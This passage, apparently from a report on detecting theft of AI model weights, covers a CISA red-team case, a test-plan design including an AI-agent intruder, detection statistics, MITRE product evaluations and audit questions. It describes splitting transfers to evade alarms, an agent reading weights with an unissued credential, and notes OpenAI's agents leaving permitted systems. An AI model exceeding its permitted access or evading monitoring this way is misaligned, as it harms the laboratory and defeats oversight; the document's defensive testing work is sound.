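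During the three-month joint phase, the testers withheld file names and addresses so the defenders had to learn to recognise behaviour. CISA reports that the defenders responded faster to known techniques and found activity they had previously missed.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a three-month test of a critical infrastructure organisation. The testers entered through a web shell that an earlier security test had probably left behind. A web shell is a hidden page that lets someone run commands on a web server. They then found 61 private SSH keys in shared folders, and some of these keys gave them full control of hundreds of servers.

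These defenders noticed much of the activity on Linux, though only after CISA had officially warned them about the web server. They noticed that someone was using an SSH key for the `root` account to log in to several machines at unusual times and for unusual lengths of time, which is good evidence for behavioural baselines. By then, the testers had used the key to reach six sensitive systems. The defenders missed most of the activity on Windows.

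Near the end, the testers deliberately performed 13 actions that should have provoked a response. The table lists some of them.

| Testers' action | Response |
|---|---|
| Ran PsExec on workstations and domain controllers from a stolen administrator's account | None identified |
| Created new administrators for the whole Windows network | None, because someone had switched off the alert; it worked in a repeat test after staff enabled it |
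| Created local administrators on a workstation and a server | Software removed the accounts' administrator rights, but nothing alerted staff |
| Tried to send out 1 GB of mock sensitive data | A proxy probably blocked it |
| Sent the data in 100 MB blocks | The transfer succeeded, and staff cut off the testers' access hours later |
| Ran a well-known malicious file on a domain controller | Security software removed it |

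The organisation caught the known malware and missed the administration tool. CISA couldn't see everything the defenders did, so the defenders may have noticed more than they reported. The data transfer also shows why an AI laboratory needs the running totals recommended earlier, since a thief could send a 2 TB model in 20,000 blocks of that size.

### A test plan for an AI laboratory

A laboratory should base its tests on its own list of likely intruders. The plan below uses the four described earlier.

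| Intruder | Tester's starting point | Tester's task | First alert to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal with a stolen login | A researcher's open session, moved to a laptop the company never issued | Upload dummy weights with an unapproved file-transfer program | Unknown device |
| State team | An administrator's workstation during approved sessions | Take over a service account and send the dummy weights out in small pieces over six weeks | Service account used from the wrong machine |
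| Malicious employee | The employee's own account and laptop | Copy dummy weights from a colleague's project to a personal account | Access to an unrelated project |
| AI agent | An ordinary task and a per-run identity | Use a credential from another project to read the dummy weights | Credential that nobody issued for the run |

A good dummy is a freely downloadable model about the same size as the laboratory's own. The tester can shrink and split it as a thief would, and nobody suffers if it leaks. The dummy should be in the real weight store under a plausible name, with the usual permissions and monitoring and no label that identifies it as a test. The tester sends it to an outside server that the laboratory controls. To test the alarms for large transfers, the tester has to send the whole file.

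Each attack also needs a harmless counterpart, such as an engineer copying a model after a failed job. Otherwise a detector that flags every copy would pass.

The organisers need written permission, a list of forbidden systems and a way to stop the test at any time. Defenders should be able to ask whether an intrusion is a test, but only after they have escalated it. The organisers should then confirm only the actions they have recorded as their own, so that nobody dismisses a real intruder as a test. If the attacker is an AI agent, network limits should keep it within the permitted systems, because OpenAI's agents did not stay within the systems they were permitted to use. Afterwards, the testers must remove every account, key and program they added, because a real intruder may use them.

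A reasonable schedule would be weekly replays, a joint exercise every three months and an unannounced operation every year. For each action, the laboratory should record what it logged, what raised an alert, who acted and how long each stage took. The table shows an invented trial with a stolen session.

| Time | Tester's action | Logged? | Alert | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Opens the session on an unknown laptop | Yes | None | None |
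| 10:20 | Reads three stored secrets | Yes | 10:24 | An analyst closes the alert as routine at 10:41 |
| 11:05 | Copies the dummy weights to a working disk | Yes | 11:07 | An analyst escalates the alert at 11:24 |
| 11:40 | Starts an upload at 1 Gbit/s | No, because a network sensor has failed | None | The on-call lead, investigating the copy, blocks the machine at 11:52 |

The trial counts as a catch because the laboratory stopped the theft after 90 GB of the 2 TB had left. It would have counted as a miss if the lead had arrived after the upload finished, no matter how many alerts had appeared. The record also shows that the laboratory needs a rule for unknown devices, better triage of alerts about secrets, and a working sensor.

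### What 30 successes out of 30 can show

Suppose a laboratory runs 30 trials and catches the intruder every time. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when m is 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the laboratory can rule out only miss rates above that. For n trials without a miss, the limit is:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Trials, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
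|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss in 30 trials raises the limit from 9.5% to about 15%.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester used six methods five times each, and the laboratory always catches or always misses a given method, the test amounts to only six trials, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 39%. Testers should therefore vary the account, machine, hour and tool. But dividing the trials among many techniques weakens the result for each one. Detecting all three trials of one technique still leaves a possible miss rate as high as 63% for that technique.

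If the team repairs a rule after a miss and repeats the same trial, a success shows that the repair worked. The miss still counts in the original estimate, and the team needs new trials to make a new one.

Harmless trials have the same limits. Even if 30 harmless tasks produced no false alarms, the false-positive rate could still be 9.5%, which would mean 950,000 false alerts a day on a network with 10 million events a day. Records from ordinary working days are a much better source for this rate.

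The 9.5% applies only to intruders who behave like the simulated ones. A state team may use a method that nobody at the laboratory thought to simulate, and running more trials with the same tester would not correct for that.

### MITRE's test of commercial products

Most laboratories will buy at least some of their detection software. MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques, regularly tests such products by imitating real hacking groups. In its 2025 round, it tested products from 11 companies against attacks modelled on the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese state group Mustang Panda, and included attacks inside a cloud service for the first time (MITRE, 2025).

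The detection tests had 90 small steps, many of which used ordinary administration tools. Sophos took part in the tests, and its account, *Game of clones*, describes how the imitation criminals used Amazon's administration service to run PowerShell on several machines. The imitation spies copied the Windows account database with `vssadmin` and sent files out with `curl`, though they also used custom malware. Legitimate administrators in the test ran some of the same discovery commands as the imitation criminals, but Sophos considered the criminals' commands worth investigating because of their context, such as a remote login from an outside address.

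MITRE publishes results for each step without scores or rankings. *EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade publication IT-Administrator, counted only alerts that explained the purpose or method of an action and appeared without anyone changing settings during the test.

| Measure | Result for the 11 products |
|---|---|
| Steps detected by the best three | 89 or 90 of 90 |
| Median number of steps detected | 33 of 90 |
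| Steps detected by the weakest | 10 of 90 |
| Median in the Scattered Spider attack | 21 of 62 (34%) |
| Median in the Mustang Panda attack | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| False alarms | 40 in total, none from the best three |

A laboratory that works mostly in the cloud should look at the Scattered Spider results separately, because one product detected 23 of the 28 Mustang Panda steps but none of the 62 Scattered Spider steps. The false-alarm figures are harder to apply because they cover only the harmless actions that MITRE planted.

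MITRE also tested whether products could block attacks. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* notes that products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked something in a test that contained only harmless activity. MITRE dropped another blocking test, in which an intruder changed a login service's trust settings, because the attack was too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration.

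The main criticism is that MITRE names the group it will imitate months in advance, so vendors can prepare their products for that group's methods. Vendors can also change settings during the test, and MITRE marks any detections that result. Sophos advertises "100% detection", but the figure comes from the run with changed settings, according to a footnote. IT-Administrator points out that such a result shows whether a vendor can adjust its product to detect a known attack. A laboratory would need someone to make similar adjustments, and its network will have old systems and exceptions that MITRE's did not.

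Participation has also fallen, from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). A MITRE executive conceded that the organisation may have made the test too hard. Field Effect (2026) has announced that it will take part in a 2026 round.

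The British company SE Labs is testing products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and others against complete attacks, and expects to publish results in January 2027. AV-Comparatives (2026) already includes harmless administrative work in its detection test and distinguishes alerts from activity that a product only records. It names only the nine products that passed, so a buyer can't tell how many failed.

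### Why coverage maps overstate protection

Security teams often summarise their detection in a coverage map, a chart showing which ATT&CK techniques they have rules or records for. The map is useful for finding techniques that nobody has considered, but a team may have very little protection against a technique marked as covered.

Some maps count activity as detected when it was only recorded. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined CrowdStrike's claim to have covered all 20 steps of a MITRE test from 2020. Those steps consisted of 174 smaller ones. The product raised alarms for 64 of these (37%), recorded 88 without raising an alarm, and missed 22. The product has probably changed since then, but vendors can still make a result look better by grouping steps this way.

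A technique may also have many variants. In Picus's simulations, security products blocked the password-stealing program Mimikatz 94% of the time when it read passwords from the Windows process that handles logins. They blocked it 17% of the time when it read other parts of memory and 3% when it read the registry. A map with one square for credential theft would not show this difference.

A map also does not show whether a rule is switched on, whether it covers every machine, or whether anyone reads its alerts. Suppose a laboratory's map is 90% full, meaning it has rules for 90% of techniques. Each rule catches 60% of the variants of its technique, 80% of machines send the necessary records, and analysts read 90% of the alerts in time. If these figures are independent, the laboratory would notice 39% of the intruder's actions.

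### Questions for an outside auditor

An auditor can learn more from raw test results than from a coverage map. The questions below are based on the failures that CISA's testers found and on problems specific to AI laboratories.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which routes to the weights has the laboratory tested? | Its list of likely intruders, with the date and result of the latest test for each |
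| Can defenders notice an intruder without a warning? | The testers' own report on an unannounced operation, with the times of entry, first alert and containment |
| How often do tests fail? | Results of every trial, including misses and later repeats |
| Do all the machines that can reach the weights send records? | A harmless command that the auditor runs on machines of their choice, then finds in the central store |
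| Does anyone read the alerts? | The time someone opened each alert in a sample that includes nights and weekends |
| Which rules are off or have exceptions? | A current list with owners and expiry dates, and proof that ordinary accounts can't read it |
| Can staff tell an AI agent from its owner? | A weight-file read that the auditor picks and staff trace to a person or an agent run |
| Can the person on call stop a theft? | A timed drill at night with dummy weights |
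| Can staff investigate without the intruder watching? | A separate communication system that works when the main accounts are compromised |

The auditor should choose the samples, because a laboratory could otherwise present its best-monitored machines. Sample size also matters, because even if 30 randomly chosen machines all send their records, up to about 10% of the others may not be sending theirs.

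The laboratories' accounts described earlier do not meet this standard. OpenAI judged its current monitoring against an attack it already understood. Anthropic based its claim of better detection on a study of its data flows rather than on a simulated theft.

A laboratory could publish how many unannounced trials it ran, how many thefts it stopped before the copy finished, and how many false alarms its analysts handle each day. An intruder could not learn from these numbers which rules to avoid.
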